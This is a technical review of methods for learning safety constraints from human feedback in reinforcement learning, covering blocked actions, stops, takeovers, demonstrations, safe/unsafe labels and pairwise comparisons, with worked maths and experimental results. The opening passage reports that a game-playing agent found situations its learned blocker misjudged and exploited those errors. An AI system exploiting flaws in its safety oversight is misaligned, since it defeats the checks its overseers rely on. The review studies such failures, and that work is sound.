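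Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of three games. With oversight, they caused none in Pong, where they were forbidden to move the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, or in Space Invaders, where they were forbidden to shoot their own barriers. Preventing catastrophes was harder in Road Runner, where the forbidden outcome was losing a life on the first level, which can happen in many ways. Oversight reduced the rate from one death in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but the program found situations that the Blocker misjudged, and a program could exploit errors in any learned cost in the same way.

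Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them, and the program never stopped causing them. In Pong, they traced this to the way the program forgot the penalty after avoiding the danger zone for a while and had to re-enter the zone to relearn it. This is a good reason to keep a learned safety check switched on after training.

The approach has two serious limits. First, all the catastrophes could be avoided at the last moment, which is not true of a car approaching a bend too fast on ice. Second, the labour was manageable only because the games were simple. Saunders and colleagues estimated that some other Atari games would take years of human oversight.

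A plain stop gives less information than a blocked action, since the person neither reviews each action nor supplies a better one. Its timing is also imprecise. At ten steps per second, a supervisor who takes half a second to react stops the robot five steps after the moment that alarmed them. In *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023) modeled a supervisor's decision to stop a robot as probabilistic, then used Bayesian inference to estimate from the stops which states were probably dangerous. Their robot learned to respect the constraints in Safety Gym.

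*Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023) checked its model against a large group of people, which is unusual in this field. The thesis behind the project, *Learning constraints from human stop-feedbacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Poletti, 2022), collected stops from 100 volunteers, and the 2023 paper reports that their behaviour matched the model reasonably well. This supports the model, but it is weaker evidence than training a robot on the volunteers' stops and measuring its safety.

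Stops are a good choice when a supervisor has to be present anyway and can recognise danger but cannot operate the machine. When the supervisor doesn't stop the robot, that is weaker evidence of safety than a "safe" label, because the supervisor may have been distracted or expected the robot to recover.

### Takeovers

In a takeover, the person takes the controls and drives until the danger has passed. This shows both the action the person rejected and a better one. Takeovers are difficult because the person has to stay alert, often for long periods, to foresee trouble and react in time.

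Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, make it easier for the person to foresee a crash. Once a second, their program calculates where the car will go if it repeats its current action for the next ten steps, and draws this path on the screen. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over with a gamepad before the car gets there. The program then assumes that the person's action would also have been better than the car's at each of the next four predicted positions. One takeover therefore provides several training examples, including some from dangerous positions that the car never reached.

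That assumption is only approximately true, since steering left may be correct now but wrong half a second later. In tests, extending the assumption from two steps to four improved the policy, but extending it further eventually made it worse. The path prediction is also approximate. A simple version that treats all other traffic as stationary worked almost as well in the simulator, with a success rate of 78% instead of 81%, but on a real road it would miss a collision with a car that is about to pull out.

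Five university students with driving licences and video-gaming experience took part. Each practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. After 10,000 steps of training in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the policy completed 76% of test drives without help, compared with 46% for the best earlier method and 95% for the people who taught it. People controlled the car for 29% of the training steps, compared with 49% for the earlier method.

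Cai and colleagues repeated the driving experiment with a trained neural network in place of the people. All seven takeover methods tested then achieved higher success rates and needed a smaller share of takeovers. Some of the differences in success were small enough to be chance, but the pattern is striking because the network drove worse than the people, completing only 83% of test drives. The network's fixed rule for taking over probably helped. Simulated interventions may therefore make a method look better than it would with people.

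The experiment had only five participants and took place entirely in simulation. The method assumes that the person always knows the right correction, and it trains a policy directly without producing a separate safety cost. The recorded takeovers could in principle serve as labels for learning a safety cost, but they would be ambiguous because participants were told to take over when the predicted path looked unsafe or illegal, or simply differed from what they wanted.

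*From Learning to Mastery*, which used takeovers to train a real road vehicle, has a similar problem. Its method, H-DSAC, learns a value for each action in each state. During a takeover, it sets the value of the person's action to +1 and that of the vehicle's rejected action to −1. It then spreads these values to earlier states, so that actions that tend to lead to takeovers lose value. Since there is no other reward, the method gives a takeover prompted by slow driving the same weight as one that saves a pedestrian.

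H-DSAC was first tested in MetaDrive, where participants used a steering wheel. The table compares it with Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), the earlier takeover method it builds on, and with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from a hand-written reward without human help.

| | H-DSAC | PVP | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Steps under human control | 14,800 | 15,700 | 0 |
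| Total safety cost during training | 32 | 34 | 7,940 |
| Successful test drives | 83% | 80% | 73% |
| Crashes per test drive | 0.31 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

SAC trained for 20 times as long as H-DSAC, but even per step, its safety cost was about 12 times as high. The two takeover methods had nearly the same success rate, and H-DSAC's clearer advantage was that it crashed less. It still crashed about once every three drives, which is far too often for road use.

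The real vehicle trained on campus roads among ordinary pedestrians, bicycles and cars. The driver could take control with a switch, the steering wheel or the pedals. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps per second, or about 2.8 hours, although the paper gives roughly two. Takeovers became more frequent again at around 50,000 steps, when the traffic grew more complex. The paper gives no real-world success rate, so the experiment shows that the training is feasible but not how safe the vehicle became.

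In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, a delivery robot learned to travel along a corridor from about seven minutes of driving, during which a human supervisor could take over. The researchers compared this method with behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy what a person did in each recorded state, using a similar amount of human data. In 20 trials of each task, the robot trained with takeovers avoided a moving person 90% of the time and made every emergency stop, while the robot trained by behaviour cloning succeeded 45% and 60% of the time. Takeovers did better because they show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes, which a careful demonstrator rarely makes.

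The burden on the operator remains the main obstacle. *UniIntervene++* (2026) points out that takeover systems generally require a person to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It gives these jobs to a second learning program and keeps the person as a last resort. Tired or distracted people also make bad corrections, so Huang and colleagues' system compares the person's action with one from a standard traffic model and uses whichever it estimates to be better.

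Takeovers are the natural choice for training on real hardware, where someone must be ready to prevent harm anyway. A designer who also wants to learn a safety cost should record why each takeover happened. Two buttons, one for danger and one for all other reasons, would be enough.

### Demonstrations

A demonstrator performs the whole task safely without saying what is unsafe, so the program has to infer the constraint from what the demonstrator avoids. This is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a grid of squares. The program plans the shortest path to a goal and compares it with the demonstrator's path, which takes a detour. It then marks the squares on the direct path as forbidden, plans again without them, and repeats this until its path matches the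 demonstrator's.

A common version expresses this as a probability. Write $r(\tau)$ for the total reward of trajectory $\tau$, and $\phi(s,a)$ for a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether action $a$ is allowed in state $s$. The model assumes that an expert chooses trajectory $\tau$ with probability

$$p(\tau) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(\tau)} \prod_t \phi(s_t,a_t),$$

and the program adjusts $\phi$ to make the demonstrated trajectories as probable as possible. The cost is then roughly $1-\phi$.

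Suppose a warehouse robot loses one point per second and can reach a shelf through the loading bay in 5 seconds, along an aisle in 8 or around the outside in 12. If all three routes are allowed, the formula gives the aisle a probability of only 5%, because $e^{-5}$ is about 20 times $e^{-8}$. An expert who always uses the aisle is therefore good evidence that the bay is forbidden, and setting $\phi$ to 0 there raises the aisle's probability to 98%. Forbidding the outside route as well adds less than two percentage points. The expert had no reason to take that route, so the demonstrations provide almost no evidence about whether it is safe. In general, demonstrations reveal a constraint only where breaking it would have increased the reward. Methods of this kind usually look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations, so they would treat the outside route as allowed.

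The example also shows why the program usually has to be given the reward. If the expert used the aisle because there was a parcel to collect on the way, the bay may be safe. Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour, so most methods assume that the reward is known and infer only the constraint. This is a strong assumption for human drivers. If a driver avoids a road because it is ugly and the assumed reward omits that preference, the program would wrongly infer that the road is dangerous.

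Because demonstrations all come from the safe side of the limit, they don't show how much further the expert could have gone. They also have to cover every context that matters. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging on a motorway, where a short gap is acceptable in slow, dense traffic and good weather but not at high speed or in bad weather. Demonstrations recorded only in dry weather don't show how large a gap is needed in the rain.

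*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents *SafeQIL*, a method that learns from demonstrations without trying to recover the constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros object that the product in the formula above is too strict, since one unfamiliar step can make an entire trajectory look forbidden and leave the machine overly cautious. They instead train a network to estimate how likely each state is to have come from the demonstrations. In familiar states, the machine mainly receives the task reward. In unfamiliar ones, it mainly receives a penalty equal to the logarithm of that estimate, which is about −0.1 for an estimate of 0.9 and −4.6 for 0.01. The method also discourages the machine from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than the closest demonstrated one, so that it does not overvalue unexplored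 shortcuts. Because the penalty applies step by step, the machine can still learn to return to safety after a mistake.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 keyboard-controlled human demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with zero cost. The table gives the average reward and cost per episode. VICRL, an earlier method, does infer an explicit constraint.

| Task | Human: reward / cost | SAC, no constraint: reward / cost | SafeQIL: reward / cost | VICRL: reward / cost |
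|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 |
| Point Circle | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 |
| Car Button | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 |
| Car Push | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 |

SafeQIL cut cost by 30% to 92% compared with the unconstrained policy, but its cost stayed well above the demonstrations' cost of zero. Its reward was negative in Car Button and Car Push, so it was barely doing the task. Its cost in Car Button also varied widely across three training runs, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 73. VICRL did better in Point Circle, where the constraint is a simple boundary, but did worse than the unconstrained policy in Point Goal.

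For comparison, RLSF earned a reward of 24.7 at a cost of 35 in its version of Point Goal, with a script labelling every step. The two experiments may differ, and a human using a keyboard is harder to learn from than an error-free script. But the large gap in reward suggests that 40 safe runs are a poor substitute for direct labels of unsafe moments.

Demonstrations are most useful when experts can do a job safely but can't explain their rules, and when the reward is easy to write down. They also provide a safer starting policy, which makes it less likely that every early segment is unsafe. They are a poor choice when people cannot easily operate the machine. Chirra and colleagues give the example of a robot whose body is very different from a human's. A person may be unable to move it well but still recognise at once that it is about to hit something.

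### The forms side by side

Developers can combine these forms. For example, a safety driver can take over to protect the public during training, and evaluators can later label the recordings only for danger.

| Form | Information gained about the cost | Burden on the person | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on every state | exactly which moments are unsafe | very high: one answer per step | too expensive for long runs; one frame may lack context |
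| Label on a segment | "safe" clears every step; "unsafe" implicates at least one | moderate, and lower for longer segments | no information if every segment is unsafe |
| Label on a whole trajectory | whether the run was free of danger, or acceptable overall | one answer per run | hard to tell which moment was to blame |
| Comparison | which of two runs is safer, including differences in severity | two runs to watch per answer | does not show where the acceptable limit lies |
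| Stop or blocked action | roughly when danger began | constant attention | late reactions; silence may not mean safety |
| Takeover | a rejected action and a better one | constant attention and operating skill | mixes danger with taste; quality falls with fatigue |
| Demonstration | what an expert avoids despite a higher reward | skill to perform the whole task | needs a known reward; unfamiliar behaviour looks unsafe |

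## Fitting a cost to safe/unsafe labels

Once evaluators have labelled some runs, a program has to convert their labels into a cost for every step, because training works by discouraging particular actions in particular states. This is ordinary classification if evaluators label each step, but it is much harder if they give only one label per run. Suppose a car clips a kerb at step 340 of a 500-step trip and the evaluator labels the trip unsafe. The label doesn't show when the mistake happened, and it applies to the 339 safe steps before the collision as much as to the collision itself. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

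RLSF marks every step of an unsafe segment as unsafe and relies on safe segments to identify which of those steps were harmless. TraCeS instead works through each run in order and estimates how much each step lowers the chance that the run is still acceptable.

### Labels on groups of items

In multiple-instance learning, a program receives bags of items with one label per bag, but not the labels of the individual items. A bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive. RLSF's labelling rule fits this description exactly, with segments as bags, states as items, and "unsafe" as the positive label.

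In their survey *Multiple Instance Learning*, Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) warn that a method can label bags (here, whole drives) well and items (individual steps) badly. It labels an unsafe bag correctly if it finds one unsafe item, whatever mistakes it makes on the others. But a single false alarm makes it mislabel a safe bag. A classifier that misjudges 1% of the items in every safe bag therefore gets all of those bags wrong and 99% of their items right. High accuracy on drives is weak evidence of accuracy on steps, and vice versa.

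Whether to copy a bag's label to its items depends on the witness rate, Carbonneau and colleagues' term for the share of items in a positive bag that are positive. Most of the copied labels are right if a car spends most of an unsafe run outside its lane, but 998 are wrong if a robot touches a shelf for only two steps in a run of 1,000. When items tend to occur together, it is also hard to tell which one is unsafe. A robot that clips shelves mainly at one junction will have approached that junction in nearly every unsafe run, so the approach can look as dangerous as the contact.

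Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, prove that the number of labelled bags needed to learn to predict bag labels grows roughly with the logarithm of the bag size. This is encouraging for predicting which drives an evaluator will reject. Finding the positive items within a bag is a different task, and it is sometimes impossible. If every bag contains both positive and negative items, every bag is labelled positive, and the labels can't be used to tell the two kinds of item apart. This happens with long segments from an untrained policy in Driver.

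Sabato and Tishby also restate a 1998 theorem by Blum and Kalai that almost justifies RLSF. If the items in each bag are statistically independent, learning from bags is as easy as learning from single items of which only one kind is ever mislabeled. RLSF makes the same simplification. But a car's position at one step nearly determines its position at the next, so the states in a segment are far from independent and the theorem does not apply.

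### Why the exact likelihood fails on long segments

RLSF starts from a formula that follows the labelling rule faithfully. Write $p(s,a)$ for the estimated probability that action $a$ in state $s$ is safe. A segment is safe only if every step in it is safe, so its probability of being safe is the product

$$P(\text{segment safe}) = \prod_{t} p(s_t,a_t).$$

The natural next step is to choose $p$ so that the observed labels are as probable as possible. This means minimising the loss

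$$L = -\Big[\,y \sum_t \log p(s_t,a_t) + (1-y)\log\Big(1-\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big]$$

averaged over all labelled segments, where $y$ is 1 for a safe label and 0 for an unsafe one.

Multiplying the per-state probabilities causes problems on long runs. Suppose the network gives every state a 0.9 probability of being safe. Over 500 steps, the product is $0.9^{500}$, or about $10^{-23}$, so the formula predicts an "unsafe" label with near certainty, even though no single state looks likely to be unsafe. If the run is in fact labeled unsafe, the loss is practically zero. So is the gradient, which the training procedure uses to adjust the network, and the label leaves the network practically unchanged. If the network instead starts at 0.5 for every state, the product is about $3 \times 10^{-151}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

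Safe labels have the opposite problem. If the network gives each state a 0.9 probability of being safe, a safe 500-step run has a loss of about 53, and all 500 states push the network in the same direction. When Chirra and colleagues trained for a few steps on this loss with whole-run labels, the gradients were large at first and then quickly vanished or exploded.

### Copying the label to every state

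Chirra and colleagues fix this by replacing one term. Where the exact loss contains $1-\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$, the new one, which they call a surrogate loss, contains $\prod_t \big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)$. The logarithm of this product is a sum, so the whole loss breaks up into separate terms for each state:

$$L^{\text{sur}} = -\Big[\,y \sum_t \log p(s_t,a_t) + (1-y)\sum_t \log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

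In practice, the program splits the segments into individual states, gives each state its segment's label, and trains an ordinary binary classifier on random samples of these states. This avoids the long product and keeps the gradients stable.

The surrogate loss is never lower than the exact loss. Chirra and colleagues prove this with an inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but a simpler argument also works. If the states were independent, $1-\prod p$ would be the probability that at least one of them is unsafe, and $\prod(1-p)$ the probability that all of them are. If all are unsafe, then at least one is, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first, and a lower probability means a higher loss. For two states with safe probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the probability that at least one is unsafe is 0.82, which gives an exact loss of 0.20, while the probability that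 both are unsafe is 0.08, which gives a surrogate loss of 2.53.

So lowering the surrogate also limits how high the exact loss can be, but the limit is very loose. For the unsafe 500-step run with $p=0.9$ at every state, the exact loss is almost zero and the surrogate is about 1,150. The correct answer even has an infinite surrogate loss whenever an unsafe segment contains a safe state, because that state has $p=1$ and the loss includes $\log(1-1)$. The surrogate's minimum is therefore not at the correct answer, and it matters how far away it is.

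### The best estimate and its error

Consider one state that appears $d_g$ times in safe segments and $d_b$ times in unsafe ones. Its share of the surrogate loss is $-d_g\log p - d_b\log(1-p)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $d_g/p = d_b/(1-p)$, and therefore

$$p^{*} = \frac{d_g}{d_g+d_b}.$$

The best estimate, $p^{*}$, is the fraction of the state's appearances that were in safe segments. RLSF then sets the cost to 1 if $p^{*}$ is below one half and to 0 otherwise.

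Suppose a harmless stretch of road appears 30 times in safe segments and 50 times in unsafe ones, perhaps because it leads to a difficult merge. Its score is $30/80 = 0.375$, so it wrongly gets a cost of 1. With the counts reversed, it would score 0.625 and correctly get a cost of 0. With correct labels, the only possible errors are false alarms. Any segment that contains an unsafe state is unsafe by definition, so that state's $d_g$ and score are both zero and it correctly gets a cost of 1.

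Chirra and colleagues use this to show that a policy's expected learned cost exceeds its expected true cost by the average number of visits it makes to safe states that the method has wrongly classified as unsafe. If a policy commits two real violations and visits three such states per run, its learned cost is 5. With a threshold of 4, the program would reject this policy, although its true cost of 2 is within the limit. It would never accept a policy whose true cost was above 4.

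False alarms can still make a hard constraint impossible to satisfy. If every run starts from the same position and evaluators label whole runs, that position's score is the share of runs that were safe. When 60% of the stored runs are unsafe, the starting position scores 0.4 and gets a cost of 1. Every policy then has a learned cost of at least 1, so none can satisfy the constraint. The problem goes away only once enough safe runs have accumulated.

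Chirra and colleagues expect the false alarms to become rarer with shorter segments or more data. Shorter segments do help, since the error disappears when each segment is one step long. More data helps only if it changes the proportions. Ten times as many labels from the same policy would give counts of 300 and 500 and the same score of 0.375.

Training can make the errors last, because the policy avoids places where the learned cost is too high and so produces no new runs there to correct it. If the cost is too low somewhere, the policy goes there and evaluators label the result. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this avoidance, together with forgetting, explains why the policy became too cautious when they kept only the most recent 100,000 steps of feedback, about two rounds' worth. They also try to offset the caution by raising the threshold, but the guarantee no longer holds if they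 raise it by more than the error, which is unknown.

### What the guarantee assumes

A policy that stays within the learned limit is guaranteed to stay within the true one only if the labels are correct, their coverage is complete and the fit is exact.

The cutoff at one half tolerates some labelling errors. If evaluators miss an unsafe state five times out of 25, it scores 0.2 and still gets a cost of 1. If they miss it 15 times, it scores 0.6 and counts as safe, so a hazard that most people fail to notice adds nothing to the cost. Unsafe states can also count as safe without any mistake if evaluators forgive brief lapses. When Low and colleagues compared RLSF with TraCeS, their script labelled a run acceptable until its total true cost reached 25, so unsafe steps were regularly labelled "safe". That comparison is weak evidence about RLSF's guarantee, which requires a stricter labelling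 rule.

Coverage requires every state to appear in the labelled data, because the formula gives zero divided by zero for any state that doesn't. In a simulator with continuous positions and speeds, a car almost never returns to the same state. The network therefore estimates unseen states from similar ones in the data, and the proof doesn't guarantee that these estimates will err towards unsafe.

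An exact fit requires the network to reproduce $p^{*}$ at every state. Real networks smooth over small differences, so they can give a narrow danger zone nearly the same value as the safe states around it. No real vehicle can meet all of these conditions, so the result does not guarantee safety, but it helps explain which way RLSF tends to err.

### TraCeS: the chance that nothing has gone wrong yet

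Write $q_t$ for the estimated probability that a run is still acceptable after step $t$, with $q_0 = 1$. Since TraCeS assumes that violations cannot be undone, $q_t$ can only stay level or fall. Low and colleagues define each step's factor as $f_t = q_t/q_{t-1}$. Multiplying the factors makes everything cancel except the last term:

$$q_T = \frac{q_1}{q_0}\cdot\frac{q_2}{q_1}\cdots\frac{q_T}{q_{T-1}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} f_t .$$

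The cost of a step is then $c_t = -\ln f_t$. In a three-step run with factors 0.99, 0.5 and 0.98, the costs are 0.010, 0.693 and 0.020, for a total of 0.723. Almost all of it comes from the second step, which halved the run's chance of being acceptable. The total can be converted back into the probability that the run is acceptable, since $e^{-0.723}$ is 0.485, the product of the three factors.

This resembles RLSF's product, but each factor in TraCeS describes how much a step changed $q_t$, given everything before it, rather than describing one state in isolation. If a drone has already hit a wall, $q_t$ is close to zero, and hitting a second wall can leave it almost unchanged. The factor is then near 1, so the second crash gets almost no cost. Behaviour that is common in rejected runs also gets little cost if it is just as common in accepted ones.

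A small recurrent network with four numbers per layer keeps a running summary of the drive. A second network compares the summaries before and after each step and produces a distribution over that step's cost, which is always positive. The spread of the distribution also helps choose which runs to label.

There is good reason to give the model a memory. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) tested reward models on tasks where the value of a step depends on earlier events. In a task that involved a key, the model without memory had an error of 7.76 when predicting a run's total reward, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for three models with memory. The model with the lowest error on totals still predicted the rewards of individual steps poorly, as the work of Carbonneau and colleagues suggests it might.

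TraCeS also fits the product of probabilities directly, which RLSF had to give up. Its code adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities and caps the cost of any single step at 7, equivalent to multiplying by about 0.0009. Raising the cap to 10 made only modest differences in four test tasks.

Frequent labels also make this fit easier. In their main experiments, Low and colleagues used a script to label the run so far every 20 steps in the longer tasks and every five in the shorter ones. If a run is acceptable at step 20 and unacceptable at step 40, the violation must have occurred between steps 21 and 40, so the labels already solve most of the credit problem.

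TraCeS was tested on the harder version, with a single verdict at the end of each run, in four tasks with 5,000 labelled runs each. Two policies kept their average true cost below the limit of 25, one slightly exceeded it at 26.6, and the HalfCheetah policy averaged 50.8. With verdicts at regular checkpoints, all four stayed under the limit with only 1,000 labelled runs. TraCeS can learn from whole-run labels, but most of the evidence for it comes from much richer feedback.

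### A limit without a known threshold

TraCeS uses a required share of acceptable runs, here 90%, instead of a threshold. If the estimates are accurate, the average of $q_T$ over the policy's runs approximates the share of acceptable runs, so the requirement becomes $\mathbb{E}[q_T] \ge 0.9$.

Constrained training methods such as PPO-Lagrangian need a sum of costs over steps, whereas $q_T$ is a product. Jensen's inequality provides a way across. It states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

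$$\ln \mathbb{E}[q_T] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\ln q_T] \;=\; -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

If the right-hand side is at least $\ln 0.9$, the left-hand side must be as well. The program can therefore enforce

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le -\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105 ,$$

which has the standard form of a constraint on average total cost. The three-step run above, with a total of 0.723, uses nearly seven times the average allowance.

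This substitution is safe but strict. Suppose 95% of a policy's runs score 1 and the other 5% score 0.001. The average score is 0.95, which meets the 90% requirement. But each bad run has a cost of $-\ln 0.001 = 6.91$, so the average cost is $0.05 \times 6.91 = 0.345$, more than three times the limit. With scores like these, the policy passes only if at least about 98.5% of its runs score 1, even though the nominal target is 90%.

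It also gets stricter as the estimator becomes more confident. If the bad runs scored one in a million, the tolerated share would fall to about 0.8%. Low and colleagues expect the gap between the two constraints to shrink during training as the scores become less variable. That is plausible once nearly all runs are acceptable, but while the policy still produces both good and bad runs, a better estimator will push their scores further apart and widen the gap. They derive an upper bound on the gap, but it is too loose to have much practical value. In the example, the gap is 0.29 and the bound is about 23,700.

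The extra strictness guards only against the error introduced by Jensen's inequality. If the estimator gives a dangerous run a score of 1, that run adds no cost, and the constraint does not protect against it.

A more obvious approach is to learn an ordinary cost and its threshold together. Low and colleagues built such a method as a baseline and got erratic results. They suggest this was partly because many pairs of cost and threshold fit the same labels equally well.

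### Learning from records alone

Both methods normally need an evaluator who can answer new questions as the policy changes. Sometimes only an archive of past runs is available, for example from a fleet of delivery robots whose supervisors stopped them when something went wrong. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case, called RCI. Each unsafe run in the archive ends at its first unsafe step and has a total cost of 1, while each safe run has a total cost of 0.

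RCI trains a recurrent network to predict a run's total cost from the steps so far. The cost of a step is the change in that prediction, and the last step's cost also includes any remaining error. Suppose the predictions during an unsafe run are 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90. The first three steps cost 0.05, 0.05 and 0.50. The fourth costs 0.30 plus the missing 0.10, which brings the total to 1. Unlike in TraCeS, the prediction can fall, so a step that moves the car out of danger can have a negative cost.

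Gelo and colleagues prove that spreading the cost leaves the set of permitted policies unchanged, however bad the predictions are, because every run keeps its original total. The proof applies to undiscounted totals. It doesn't show that the cost lands on the right steps, since it holds even for a useless network, which would leave the whole cost on the last step.

They acknowledge a deeper limitation, that the method finds statistical associations and not causes. Drivers often brake hard just before a crash, so the method could predict higher risk from hard braking and assign it a cost, even though braking was the right response. RLSF and TraCeS share this weakness because they also learn from what tends to accompany a bad label.

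An archive may also contain confirmed bad runs, such as accident reports, with no labels on the rest. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, used 50 bad runs and 200 unlabelled ones that mixed good and bad. Their program repeatedly draws one group of runs from each set and adjusts the cost so that the bad group has the higher average total. If half the unlabelled runs are good, a group of eight contains at least one good run 99.6% of the time, so the comparison is usually correct. In a swimming task with groups of 128, single-step fragments of runs worked about as well as ten-step ones. This method treats many harmless fragments from bad runs as bad, but averaging over a large group reduces the effect of these errors. They judged the learned cost by the policies it produced, so its accuracy at each step is unknown.

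### How closely learned costs match true ones

Chirra and colleagues plotted the learned cost next to the true cost, which is known in a simulator, for two tasks. In Point Goal, where the script labelled every step, the two matched closely once there was enough data. This suggests the classifier works but doesn't test credit assignment, because each label already applies to a single step. Point Circle tests credit assignment by giving only one label for each 500-step run. There the learned cost correlated strongly with the true cost and was slightly too high, as the theory predicts.

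But Point Circle is a favourable case, because the true cost depends only on whether the robot has crossed a straight boundary, and a robot that crosses it is likely to stay on the wrong side for a while. When Chirra and colleagues used longer segments in Point Goal, where contact with an obstacle is brief, the overestimation was considerably larger and the policy performed much worse. The witness rate explains the difference. The Point Goal results are more relevant to a warehouse robot that occasionally brushes a shelf.

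Before policy training began, the TraCeS estimator was 89% to 97% accurate on held-out labels across the tasks. In Walker2d, its predicted chance of acceptance was high for runs with a true cost below the limit of 25, dropped quickly above it, and varied most near it. These results concern whole or partial runs, so they don't establish that the estimator correctly identified which steps made a run unsafe.

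Low and colleagues report that the learned cost of individual steps usually peaked near the moment when the running total of true cost passed 25. It was above the run's average within five steps of that moment and below average in steps with no true cost. Both differences are in the expected direction, but a below-average cost is a weak test for a harmless step. The peaks are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the labels in the longer tasks had already narrowed the violation down to 20 steps.

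Those peaks also show that TraCeS learns something other than the true cost. The simulator assigns a cost of 1 to every unsafe step, whereas the learned cost is concentrated around the step that used up the allowance. Low and colleagues describe the learned costs as surrogates for training, not as a recovery of the true ones. A surrogate is fine for a single robot with a fixed limit, but a designer who later wanted to halve the limit would need new labels, because the old limit is built into the cost. With RLSF, the designer could keep the learned cost and change the threshold.

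Gelo and colleagues mapped the future cost that their policies predicted at different positions on a highway. A baseline trained on the raw stop labels predicted almost no cost until the final unsafe position, even when the car was dangerously close to another. A second baseline, which partly relied on copying labels, as RLSF does, predicted cost only in a small area around the danger. With RCI, the predicted cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic. An earlier warning is useful to a policy, but the paper includes no map based on the true cost, so the gradual rise could be accurate or too cautious.

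| | RLSF | TraCeS | RCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | whether any step in a segment was unsafe | whether the run so far is acceptable | where the first unsafe step occurred |
| What the designer sets | threshold on total cost | share of runs that must be acceptable | threshold on total cost |
| Cost of one step | 0 or 1 | 0 to 7 | any size, including negative |
| Uses earlier steps | no | yes | yes |
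| New labels during training | yes | yes | no |
| Typical error | safe states that often occur in unsafe segments get a cost | the limit is stricter than the stated target | cost falls on steps that accompany danger without causing it |

None of the three studies reports how often the learned cost misses an unsafe step or how often it penalises a safe one, though these rates are the most direct measure of its accuracy. Measuring them in a simulator would take very little work, because the script that labels whole runs can also label every step.

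## Fitting a cost to comparisons and to evaluators who differ

Comparisons capture differences in severity that safe/unsafe labels miss. Fitting a cost to comparisons requires a model of how people choose, and most work in this area uses the same one.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each option a hidden score. The larger the gap between two scores, the more predictable the choice. For safety, the score is a trajectory's total learned cost $C(\tau)$, the sum of the costs of its steps. The probability that an evaluator judges $\tau_1$ safer than $\tau_2$ is

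$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\frac{e^{-C(\tau_1)}}{e^{-C(\tau_1)}+e^{-C(\tau_2)}}=\sigma\big(C(\tau_2)-C(\tau_1)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

Suppose the learned cost is 1 for a warehouse robot's first run and 3 for its second, in which it brushes a shelf. The gap is 2, so the model predicts that evaluators will call the first run safer 88% of the time. With costs of 1 and 1.2, the figure would be 55%. Training adjusts the costs to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. With the original costs, an answer that the first run is safer adds $-\ln 0.88 = 0.13$ to the loss, while the opposite answer adds 2.13 and leads training to move the two costs closer together.

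The S-shaped curve $\sigma$ assumes that people's mistakes follow one particular distribution. Normally distributed errors give a slightly different curve, as Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) explain in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The two curves differ most in the size of the gap they imply between runs when evaluators almost all agree, as they do when one run is a disaster.

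Comparisons can also help with credit assignment. If two runs are identical except for one swerve, the costs of the shared steps cancel in the subtraction and only the swerve affects the prediction. Two runs picked at random differ almost everywhere, so comparing them helps much less.

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

The formula depends only on the difference between two costs. Adding 10 to the cost of every run changes none of its predictions, which is why PbCRL also needs safe/unsafe labels to locate the limit. Even with labels, a further problem remains, because the constraint limits the average cost. Suppose a policy produces three runs and the threshold is 25:

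| | Run A | Run B | Run C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 10 | 20 | 90 | 40 |
| Learned cost | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

The learned cost ranks all three runs correctly and puts each on the correct side of the threshold, but a policy can meet the limit under the learned cost even though its true average cost is far over it.

Li and colleagues argue that this kind of error is typical. A robot that has just hit an obstacle is still among obstacles, so one violation often leads to others, and a few runs have very high costs. This makes the distribution of costs heavy-tailed. The costs they fitted with the plain Bradley-Terry model had a roughly symmetric distribution and underestimated the average.

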